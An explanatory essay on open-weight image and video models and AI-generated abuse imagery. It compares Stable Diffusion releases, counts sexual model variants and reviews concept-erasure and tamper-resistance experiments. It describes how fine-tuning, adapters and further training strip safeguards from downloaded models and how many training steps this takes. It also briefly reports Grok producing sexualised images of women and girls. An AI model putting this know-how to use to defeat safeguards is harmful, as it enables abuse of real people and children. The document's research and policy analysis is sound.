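# Open image-generation models and abuse imagery: what the case shows about releasing more dangerous AI

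## Open weights, image safeguards and the argument from precedent

An image-generation model is a program that makes a picture from a written description. Several companies offered such models to the public in 2022. Some kept the model on their own servers, where they could refuse requests and block users. Stability AI, a London company, instead published its model, Stable Diffusion, in August of that year for anyone to download. Within months people were sharing modified versions, and some used them to make sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. The main closed services blocked such images at the time.

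Policy writers now cite the episode in debates that have little to do with images. They argue that if the safeguards on a downloadable image model failed so quickly, those on a downloadable model that can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack will fail too. Whether that follows depends on how developers build these models and how other people modify and share them.

### What a model is, and what it means to release one

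Stable Diffusion and most of its rivals are diffusion models. To train one, a developer collects a huge number of captioned pictures and adds random noise to them, from a slight amount to enough to hide the picture completely. Given a noisy picture and its caption, the model estimates which part is noise. The training software compares the estimate with the noise it added, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and subtracts the model's estimate step by step, guided by the user's description, until an image appears.

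Those internal numbers are the weights. The first version of Stable Diffusion has about a billion of them, in a file small enough for a home computer. That file contains everything the model learned, so anyone who has it can run or alter the model without asking permission.

Much of the usefulness and much of the danger of such a model come from combining things it learned separately. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a model with concepts of "child" and of sexual activity can join the two unless effective safeguards prevent it. In *Position* (2026), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues tested this kind of combination with harmless stand-ins. They trained models on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. Once the amount of training data passed a threshold,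 the models could produce blond people in glasses, although no training picture showed one.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run privately and modify. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can reach the model only through those servers. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and training code. They also stress that the owner of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but nobody can reverse an open release.

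There are good reasons to publish weights all the same. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organisations with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, and small teams can adapt it to a language that the big companies neglect. Tse and colleagues list these benefits and several more. (One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, releases open-weight models itself.)

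### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model producing harmful output. Developers of image models have five main kinds to choose from.

| Layer | What it does | Once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The developer removes a kind of content before training, so that the model never learns it well | Remains, though further training can teach the missing content |
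| Training against unwanted output | The developer trains the model to refuse or suppress certain images | Remains at first; further training can reverse it |
| Request filter | Software checks the user's description and blocks some of them | The user can do without it |
| Output filter | Software checks the finished picture before the user sees it | The user can do without it |
| Accounts and monitoring | The owner registers users, looks for abuse and suspends offenders | Gone |

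According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported four of these five (all but the second row) for DALL-E 2, the closed image service it launched in April 2022.

The right-hand column mostly reflects whether a user can remove the safeguard from the model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction. Training changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain when someone downloads the model, whereas a filter is a separate program that the user can remove. The institute still sees some use in releasing open models with filters, because they prevent accidents and stop users who lack the skill to bypass them.

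Once people have downloaded a model, no one can directly monitor how they use it. The only evidence is indirect, such as where copies are hosted, how many people download them and what the resulting images look like. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem. A licence that forbids abuse still applies after the download, but Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for open weights.

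That leaves the two training layers, and the second is weak. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from an international panel of researchers, a small amount of further training reverses even the techniques that were supposed to resist it. Filtering the training data seems more robust, since it is hard to make a model draw what it never learned. But developers have to filter more than the abuse imagery itself, because models can combine concepts. Kale and colleagues therefore discuss removing adult sexual content as well. They cite an experiment that used glasses as a stand-in for nudity, in which the models could still produce a child wearing glasses even after the experimenters had removed 94% of the pictures of children.

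Developers also cannot test this safeguard as they would others. US law prohibits deliberately generating child abuse imagery, even to test whether a model can produce it, so developers use harmless proxies or skip the test. A new UK law will let authorised organisations run such checks under strict conditions.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change what it produces. Most people who do it have innocent aims, such as making pictures in a house style. An adapter achieves a similar result without changing the original weights. It is a small file of extra numbers that alter the base model's calculations when a user runs the two together. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A user can keep one base model and many adapters, such as one for a style and another for a particular face.

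A "model variant" is a modified version of a base model, or an adapter for it, that someone other than the developer has shared. The Internet Watch Foundation blames adapters in particular for the spread of AI-made abuse imagery, because they reduced the skill, time and money needed to customise a model, and because small files that work offline are very hard to remove from circulation.

Anyone who modifies an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards, even if they mean no harm. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them onerous. Tamper resistance measures how much further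 training a safeguard withstands before it fails. A report that a safeguard failed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much training it took.

### Two kinds of abuse imagery, and their victims

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, also count threats to make or share such images, because a threat is enough for extortion. They avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent. For a similar reason, specialists now say "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) instead of "child pornography". AI CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old classmate is both NCII and AI CSAM, and it may well come from an undressing service, an app or site that turns an ordinary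 photograph into a fake nude image.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that making or possessing CSAM is a crime in the UK however it was produced, including when it uses a real child's likeness. Most synthetic CSAM has victims, but other countries' laws vary, partly because of an intuition that a synthetic picture has none.

The plainest case is an image of a real person. Other people recognise her (it is usually a woman or a girl), and she suffers the humiliation or blackmail whether the image was photographed or generated. Ding and colleagues also describe a wider effect: women withdraw from online life for fear of being targeted. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook.

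Offenders also fine-tune models on photographs of past abuse to make new images of the same child. The Internet Watch Foundation has documented adapters built from images of a survivor it calls Olivia, who suffered abuse between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn, recounts that in December 2023 Stanford researchers found CSAM in the training data of a base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

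Thorn adds that synthetic images harm even children who do not appear in them. Police officers search abuse imagery for children they can still rescue, and convincing fakes waste their time. Foundation analysts can sometimes tell that a picture is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened.

That leaves images of invented children made by models whose developers kept abuse imagery out of the training data. Campaigners often argue that viewing such material feeds a sexual interest in children and leads some viewers on to contact with them. The foundation cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who view CSAM, 44% of whom said it had made them think about seeking contact with children. The survey predates these image models and cannot separate the effect of viewing from an existing inclination. This argument is the weakest part of the case for harm, and the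 other harms do not depend on it.

### From developer to user

"The developer" is a simplification, because several organizations contributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to Thorn's history of the model, the company Runway ML released it in October 2022, based on work with a research group at a Munich university. Stability AI supplied computing power, and the nonprofit LAION curated the training data with money from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

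The weights go from the developer to a model-sharing site, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which hosts models and their variants. Modifiers download the weights, fine-tune them and often upload the result for others to modify again, so a popular model can go through this process many times. Some variants end up in apps with simple interfaces, whose users may not know what model they are using. Private individuals download other variants directly and run them at home.

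Kamachee and colleagues call developers and sharing sites the "critical bottlenecks", the points in the chain where someone could intervene. Thorn is less confident about the developers. It observed that the variants most popular with offenders came from hobbyists and informal groups, and judged that even careful data curation by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had been careful too. It still regards that curation as essential. The two disagree about how much a good decision by the original developers affects the rest of the chain, and a later, filtered version of Stable Diffusion is a partial test.

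The last link is also the least documented. Undressing services say they use generative AI but not which model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection. Some services may not depend on the 2022 generation of models. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) links nearly 200 undressing programs to open face-swapping tools, a family that dates to 2017. Traffic to an undressing service is therefore poor evidence about Stable Diffusion until someone shows which model the service uses.

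### The argument in five premises

Casper and colleagues discuss the image case in one sentence, as their first example of a "growing precedent" for people fine-tuning and sharing open-weight models for harmful uses. The full argument from precedent needs five premises.

1. People could remove the safeguards cheaply.
2. They did remove them, at scale.
3. This added harm beyond what other tools already allowed.
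4. Nobody could undo the release.
5. The same will hold for more dangerous capabilities.

The first four claims describe what has already happened, and the fifth is a forecast. Someone can accept the first four and still reject the conclusion.

The most direct evidence on premise 1 comes from experiments in which researchers take a protected model, train it further and record when the protection fails. Release documents also matter because they show which safeguards a model had to begin with. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the makers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on weakly curated web data and released it with a detachable filter and a licence. Removing the safeguards from such a model proves little about models whose developers built safeguards into the weights. The 2022 release on its own is therefore better evidence that this model had hardly any safeguards than that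 safeguards on open models do not hold.

The evidence for premise 2 consists of audits and counts of model variants on sharing sites, visits to undressing services, hotline reports and police cases. For example, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined variants that depict identifiable people and found no reference to the subject's consent in any of the descriptions sampled. Counts miss whatever happens on private machines, and it is rarely possible to tell from a picture which model made it. Casper and colleagues write that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI CSAM. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* has almost the same sentence, so the two are better treated as one piece of evidence. Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, which both study offender communities, report much the same from their own observation, and their reports are stronger support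 for the claim.

Premise 3 is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allowed. Kale and colleagues describe the marginal risk of AI CSAM as "immediate, quantifiable", but measuring added harm requires a baseline. That baseline could be the world before 2022, which already had photo editors and face-swapping programs, or a world in which only closed services had been available. Closed services fail too, as xAI's chatbot Grok did in late 2025 when it produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Before-and-after comparisons use the first baseline, while using the second requires examining what closed services allowed when their owners were careless.

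Casper and colleagues illustrate premise 4 with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The premise is close to certain if it means that copies will survive, but much more doubtful if it means that nothing done afterwards matters. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can still slow the spread. Kamachee and colleagues compare the situation to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. Data on how availability and use changed after sites took models down would settle whether such measures matter.

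The image case provides the least evidence about premise 5. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a general version of the claim, that risks spread irreversibly once weights are released and that safeguards are relatively easy to remove. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, is more guarded and calls it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. Two differences from image models already look important. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits that risk mostly to well-resourced actors, whereas image models ran on home computers from the start. Casper and colleagues read the research as showing that filtering out a whole field of science gives more durable protection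 than filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The relevant evidence therefore comes from tests on language models and studies of what an attacker would still need after getting the model's answer.

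## Comparisons between releases: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and open video models

People who cite image models as a precedent usually have the first Stable Diffusion in mind, a model with hardly any safeguards in its weights. Three months later, Stability AI released a second version that anyone could also download, but it had removed adult content from the training data. The two releases are close to a natural experiment on whether safeguards on open-weight models make a difference. People used the first version far more for sexual images, which suggests that they do. It is hard to say how much of that gap the filter caused, because other things also changed between the versions.

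| Release | Weights | Training data | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Closed | Sexual content filtered out | Request and output filters, registered users, suspensions |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x, August to October 2022 | Open | Web pictures, weakly filtered | Detachable output filter, licence |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, November 2022 | Open | Web pictures, adult content strictly filtered | Licence |
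| Stable Diffusion 2.1, December 2022 | Open | The same, with a looser filter | Licence |
| Stable Diffusion XL, July 2023 | Open | Filtering not disclosed | Licence |
| Wan 2.1, February 2025 | Open | One sentence on filtering | None reported against sexual misuse |

### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion 1

OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It turned a sentence into a near-photographic picture. Earlier generators could not do this reliably, and making such a picture in a photo editor took time and skill. Besides its filters, OpenAI blocked celebrities' names, asked new users what they planned to use the service for and had outside testers look for weaknesses. Researchers later got some sexual images past these defences, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

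Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion, its rival to DALL-E 2, in August 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day, and the model ran on a home graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory. Researchers got the weights first. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported then that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. The public release followed within days, and Willison (2022) noted it in *22nd August 2022*. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* emphasised that the licence concerned ethical and legal use.

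Stability AI ran a large test before the release, and observers had noticed the missing filters. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had used the test to look for this kind of abuse.

At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion 1 mostly made images of celebrities. In September 2022 researchers published a way to teach a model a new face from three to five photographs, and volunteers then built simple interfaces around the models. After that, a private person with a few pictures online could become a target. Stability AI made this possible by releasing the weights, but other people did much of the work that made abuse easy.

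Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1 is a poor test of the effects of openness. Besides who held the weights, they differed in training data, filters and user registration, and the gap between them reflects all these differences together. A closed service can also fail badly when its owner permits it, as Grok later did.

### What the training data contained

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of links to about 5.8 billion captioned web pictures. The nonprofit LAION compiled the list but did not host the pictures. The developers trained version 1 mainly on a subset that a program had selected for beauty, based on ratings from early testers.

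In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies abuse of the internet, reported that the list included child sexual abuse material. His team could not look at the pictures, so they relied on software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a short code. They compared these codes with child-protection organisations' databases of known abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the team also used searches for similar pictures and automatic classifiers to find material missing from those databases. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

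The counts differ because one covers confirmed items and the other suspected ones. Thiel reported "many hundreds" of known items, plus new ones that outside organisations verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected items, or about one picture in 1.8 million. This is likely an undercount, since Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) noted that the researchers had examined only a small part of the material.

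It is unclear how much such a small share of the training data affected the models, because nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the images. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought it likely that the images made harmful output easier, and pointed out that some victims appeared many times. A model learns a picture better the more often it appears in the training data. Stability AI told reporters that it had filtered the LAION data before training. It also mentioned filters on requests and outputs, but those applied only on the company's own platform. Thorn treats version 1.5 as a model trained on CSAM.

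Removing all of them would not have been enough, because version 1.5 had also learned the concepts of children and adult sexual content, which a model can combine into such images. For version 2, Stability AI chose to remove the adult content.

### The dispute over version 1.5

Before that happened, Runway, not Stability AI, uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face in October 2022. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on its page, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had asked for the model's removal and had called it a leak of its intellectual property. Thorn describes version 1.5 as still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to abusing children.

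Runway's chief executive replied in the thread. He called the version a continuation of Runway's own earlier work, denied any breach, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

Several participants believed that Stability AI had been holding version 1.5 back until it could make sexual misuse harder, following complaints from a US congresswoman. Nobody in the thread could prove it, though it would fit what the company did with version 2. If they were right, Stability AI wanted to wait but could not make the model's other contributors do so. One person also quoted the licence on the earlier versions, which gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute the model and anything built from it. The developers had therefore given up the legal means of recalling those versions as well as the technical ones.

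The Stable Diffusion 1 family includes a release that the family's best-known sponsor had tried to stop, so "the developer's decision" is hard to identify in the comparison that follows.

### What changed in version 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022. Its training data was filtered with a LAION detector that scores how likely each picture is to be unsafe. Microsoft, which offers version 2.1 in its model catalogue, gives the cut-off for the training data as a score of 0.1 and labels it "conservative". A cut-off that low excludes some pictures that the detector rates as probably harmless.

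Users objected at once. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that people could fine-tune the model on sexual content if they wanted it, conceding that users could undo the safeguard. He justified the safeguard by saying that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model containing both sexual content and images of children.

The filter also made the model worse for ordinary users. A detector with a strict cut-off rejects swimwear, bare shoulders and a good deal of art, and a model trained on fewer images of bodies draws bodies worse. One user quoted by Creative Bloq claimed that the filter rejected every other classical painting. Some of the complaints were exaggerated, but Stability AI partly agreed with them. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) credited the new dataset with better buildings,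 interiors, wildlife and landscapes. But the filter had also cut the number of people in the data, and about two weeks after version 2.0 the company released version 2.1 with a less restrictive filter.

Users made the same complaint in June 2024 about a smaller model from the Stable Diffusion 3 series. They posted pictures of badly distorted human bodies, and many blamed the removal of adult content from the training data. This was plausible, but nobody tested it by training the same model without the filter.

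Version 2 changed more than filtering, so comparing it with version 1 does not isolate filtering's effect. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, described a new text encoder, the component that converts a user's words into numbers that guide the picture. The same description now gave a different result, so users had to relearn how to get what they wanted. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, the release also lacked most celebrity images, and people were angriest that the names of famous modern artists no longer worked. Accounts differ on whether Stability AI removed the names deliberately, but users who had built their methods around them were affected either way.

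### Counting what people built on each version

Kamachee and colleagues compared the versions on Civitai, the most prominent site for sharing sexual model variants. They searched its pictures using three explicit words and counted the variants tagged as sexual content. Their 2026 revision adds Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The last column below is the number of sexual variants divided by the ratio.

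| | Sexual-content search hits | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to ordinary variants | Ordinary variants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.x | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Version 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

The paper finds a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use. In raw counts, version 1 has about 199 times as many sexual variants as version 2 and at least 1,400 times as many search hits.

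But version 1 also has about 80 times as many *ordinary* variants. People who made landscapes, cartoon characters or house styles avoided version 2 as well. An unpopular model will have few sexual variants for the same reason that it has few variants of any kind. The 199-fold gap is the product of two parts:

199 ≈ 81 (fewer ordinary variants) × 2.45 (a smaller ratio of sexual to ordinary ones)

On this reading, only the second part measures a shift away from sexual content in particular. That shift is about 2.5-fold, which is a real difference but much smaller than 199.

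The search hits suggest a larger shift. Version 1 has at least 1.6 hits for every variant of any kind, and version 2 has about 0.11, a gap of roughly 14-fold or more. This measure is crude because one picture can match several search words, the site stops counting at 100,000 results, and the number of variants only roughly indicates how much people used each version. Still, pictures are closer to actual use than variants are, which is a reason not to treat 2.5 as the final figure.

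A good objection to the whole adjustment is that the filter itself may have driven users away. Many users wanted sexual images, and many others wanted pictures of people, which the filter had made worse. If their leaving also reduced the number of ordinary variants, that drop is partly an effect of the filter, and dividing by ordinary variants removes part of the effect being measured. Statisticians warn against adjusting for something the treatment has changed for this reason.

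Kamachee and colleagues have some evidence for this reply. They found posts on general image-making forums in which users said that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual content. But the new encoder and the loss of artists' names would also have annoyed people who never wanted a sexual image. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the model's design or community preferences may have contributed.

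Sharing sites also magnify small differences in popularity. Each new variant or guide for version 1 made it more attractive to the next user, so a moderate preference in the first weeks could grow into an 80-fold gap over a few years, whatever caused the preference. A lack of tools for version 2 is a less likely explanation for the gap, at least for ordinary uses, because Microsoft offered a way to adapt version 2.1 to a new subject with five to ten pictures.

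So the filter's effect is probably between a few-fold and 199-fold, and the counts are not enough to narrow that range. Even a few-fold effect matters for policy, because a developer changed the training data of a model that anyone could download and alter, and for years afterwards sexual content made up a smaller share of what people built on it.

SDXL has the highest ratio of the three models, so the ratio fell with version 2 and then rose again, which makes it unlikely that interest in sexual variants was simply declining. But SDXL does not confirm the effect of filtering, because Stability AI did not disclose what it had done about sexual content in the model's training data. Kamachee and colleagues write that the company "appears to have reverted" to training on such content, but they infer this partly from the amount of sexual material that people made with SDXL. It would be circular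 to then use the training data to explain why people made so much of that material.

### Version 2 never stood alone

When Stable Diffusion 2 came out, version 1 was already on thousands of computers. Anyone who wanted sexual images could go back to version 1 instead of retraining version 2.

The comparison exaggerates the strength of version 2's filter, because people who could use an easier open model had little reason to try to defeat it. Had version 2 been the only open model, motivated users would have put much more work into fine-tuning it. The low count of sexual variants shows that they preferred an easier model, but not what they could have done without one. Laboratory experiments are needed to measure how much further training a filtered model withstands.

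Filtering version 2 probably prevented little abuse, because people put off by the filter could use version 1 instead. The release therefore doesn't show how much good a filter could do. If Stability AI had filtered the first release, users would have had no comparable unfiltered model, at least until another developer published one. Version 2 also doesn't really test Thorn's doubts about how much the original developers' curation could achieve, because hobbyists had no need to undo the filter's effects.

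The counts also measure sexual content, most of which is not abuse. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual images in general tracks its use for non-consensual ones. They rely on this assumption because searching for abuse imagery is illegal or unethical and offenders hide it. But some sexual variants produce cartoons or adults who do not exist, so a filter could reduce abuse by more or less than it reduces sexual content generally. The most determined offenders may also be the most willing to do the extra training, in which case the counts overstate the filter's effect on the group that matters most.

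### Ten families of video model

In 2025, video generators reached the stage that image generators had reached in 2022, and Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern. They began with the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in the month before 8 October 2025. These fell into ten families, where a family is all versions of one developer's model and everything derived from them.

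To find places where they could count use, they explored more than 50 sites, apps and chat groups, most of which gave no usable numbers. They settled on six Reddit forums (three general and three devoted to sexual content), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual search results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual material than in ordinary material.

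This design already accounts for the popularity problem that complicates comparing the two Stable Diffusion versions. The table gives the ratios for six of the ten families.

| Family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai | Data filtering disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data | None |
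| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | None |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Unspecified, by email |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no data | None |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the only family above 1 on all three measures. It accounts for 62% of the sexual model results on Civitai and the archive, and 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. That is only slightly higher than its 91% share of ordinary videos there.

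The paper also lists the Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video families as disproportionately sexual. The evidence for these is weaker, since each exceeds 1 on a single measure and falls below it on any others. LTX-Video scores 2.33 on one measure and 0.04 on another, which suggests that the counts are noisy. The searches used the models' names, and some, such as "mochi" and "cosmos", are ordinary words that could match unrelated results.

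*T2VSafetyBench* (2024) tested four video generators with requests for prohibited content and found Stable Video Diffusion almost flawless at avoiding sexual output. Yet the same model has the largest share of sexual search results on Reddit. Both findings can be right, because the benchmark measured how the model responded to requests, while the searches picked up whatever people later discussed or built with it, including modified versions. For an open-weight model the search results matter more, and a good score before release is weak evidence of what will follow.

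A low score on the same benchmark does not always mean that a model is safe. Open-Sora, another of the four, produced little sexual content partly because it was bad at understanding requests. Wan's greater capability may explain some of its prominence, since people who want realistic video of any kind choose the best model they can run. In *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's Wan Team claims better results than both open and commercial rivals. The smaller of its two models needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. Alibaba released the code and all the models, and followed version 2.1 with version 2.2 in July 2025.

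### Why Wan's filter seems not to have been enough

Alibaba's report describes its safety filtering in a single sentence. An internal safety model scored all the training data, and the team removed inappropriate content based on the scores, according to the report. This was one of nine checks, including ones for visual appeal and watermarks, that together removed about half of the initial collection. The report does not give the share removed for sexual content, the definition of "inappropriate", or the cut-off score.

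On its face this is the same safeguard as in Stable Diffusion 2, with a very different result. There are several possible reasons.

The filter's cut-off may have been lenient. Stability AI had learned in 2022 that a strict filter makes generated pictures of people worse, and a company competing on realistic human movement has good reason to avoid that. The detector may also have missed a lot, since Wan was trained on billions of pictures and videos and even a small error rate would leave many sexual items in. If, hypothetically, 1% of a billion items were sexual and the detector missed one in twenty of those, half a million would remain. Or the filter may have worked well and people then retrained the model. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models more consistent or specialise them for sexual content.

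If Wan's filter was lenient or inaccurate, a better one could work, and Wan is evidence about Alibaba's effort. If the filter was good and people overcame it, Wan is evidence against filtering in general. Kamachee and colleagues write that they cannot assess Alibaba's approach, and the company did not reply to their questions. Their paper's title nonetheless claims that company choices "predictably" shape misuse, which for video goes beyond what they could show. In the table, the one family whose published report mentions filtering has the highest ratio on Reddit, and Mochi 1, whose developer reported nothing, has about the lowest ratio anywhere.

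It would be just as wrong to conclude that filtering backfires. The developers who said nothing may have filtered more than Alibaba did.

Kamachee and colleagues checked the ten developers' public documents for five things: filtering of training data, training against sexual output, tests of what the model could produce, a staged release, and any mention of non-consensual imagery in the licence. They also wrote to all ten and received one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered their data and tested the model but did not explain how. Counting those two answers, the researchers still found nothing for 41 of the 50 entries. Half of the licences mention non-consensual imagery. No developer described training against sexual output or a staged release, and only Cosmos, a family of models built for robotics and similar uses, came with a published account of tests for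 sexual content. None reported testing a model after fine-tuning, although fine-tuned variants cause much of the harm. The researchers searched only for documents in English, so Chinese developers may have published more in Chinese.

Researchers could compare Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 because Stability AI named the detector it used and said what it removed. None of the ten video developers has published that much, so anyone who wants to know whether filtering works for video would have to train the models themselves.

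## Experiments on how long safeguards last in downloadable image models

Researchers have tested how long safeguards last in downloadable still-image models. They train a model or alter an existing one, try to defeat its safeguard, and record how much work that takes.

Most of these experiments measure how long a safeguard lasts in training steps. In one step, the software shows the model a small batch of pictures and adjusts the weights once. The size of the batches and the strength of the adjustments vary, so 500 steps in one laboratory can amount to more training than 1,000 in another. Experimenters also check how much the safeguard reduces the model's ordinary abilities, because a model that produced only noise would withstand any attack but be useless.

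The experiments that matter are on safeguards inside a model's weights. Detachable filters hardly need an experiment, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Users can also leave out software that steers an image away from nudity while the model generates it, which *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists as an alternative to filtering the training data or changing the weights.

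### Removing a concept after training

Retraining a whole model on filtered data is expensive, and Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still produce nudity afterwards. They altered a finished model instead. For a given noisy picture, they took two noise estimates from the original model, one with the word for the unwanted concept and one without it. The difference between the two is what the word contributes. They then trained a copy of the model to aim for

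estimate without the word − η × (estimate with the word − estimate without it)

so that the copy moves away from the concept. The number η sets how hard it is pushed.

To measure how well nudity had been removed, they generated 4,703 pictures from a standard set of risky descriptions and counted exposed body parts with a detector. To measure how well the model still made ordinary pictures, they used 30,000 everyday captions. Later researchers kept these tests and improved the scores. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), one older method still left signs of nudity in 9.27% of the pictures, and the paper's new method damaged picture quality less than its rivals. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) presents a method that trains against many descriptions of a concept instead of a single keyword, and uses the same two tests.

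Those tests show how the model behaves as released, which is what matters for a closed service, but not what happens once someone else has the weights. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that attackers could easily make models produce content that had been removed. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues measured how quickly further training brings such content back, both after ordinary removal and after a hardened version they developed. The figures below are scores for unsafe output from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which scored 71.13 before any removal.

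| Steps of further training | Ordinary removal | Hardened removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.45 | 2.82 |
| 50 | 39.44 | 8.45 |
| 100 | 48.59 | 33.80 |
| 200 | 54.23 | 33.80 |
| 300 | 57.75 | 43.66 |

Ordinary removal lost about half its effect within 50 steps. The hardened version took between 200 and 300 steps to reach the same score. That is four to six times as much work for the attacker, but still very little.

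### Training a model to resist retraining

A model that fails to draw something can still carry information about it in its inner layers, which would explain why a removed concept returns so fast. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to destroy that information in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They alternated between training the model as usual on harmless pictures and, on pictures of the unwanted concept, training it to make worse noise estimates and pushing the activity of its inner layers towards random noise.

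The GIFT paper compares its method with Gandikota's and with IMMA, an earlier attempt to make models resist retraining. When the models were retrained on Van Gogh's style, the one treated with Gandikota's method recovered it by step 100. IMMA resisted, but it also damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the model produced near-copies of its training pictures whatever the prompt, and could not, for instance, paint a cat in the style.

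After 2,500 steps of further training on explicit pictures, the GIFT model still produced noise or failed images, but it could learn harmless subjects. Kamachee and colleagues use this as their example of content removal that resists relearning, and 2,500 steps still seems to be the highest published figure for explicit content in an image model.

The 2,500-step result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers showed pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of retraining and tested no further, so nobody knows when the defence fails. For explicit content, they gave example images but no count of how many attempts failed, and the attack used fewer than 40 pictures. The art-style experiments are a better guide because they covered ten artists and included measurements. They suggest that complete blocking ends much sooner. Abdalla and colleagues say that the method handles one concept at a time,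 needs a representative collection of the unwanted pictures, and could fail against more sophisticated retraining.

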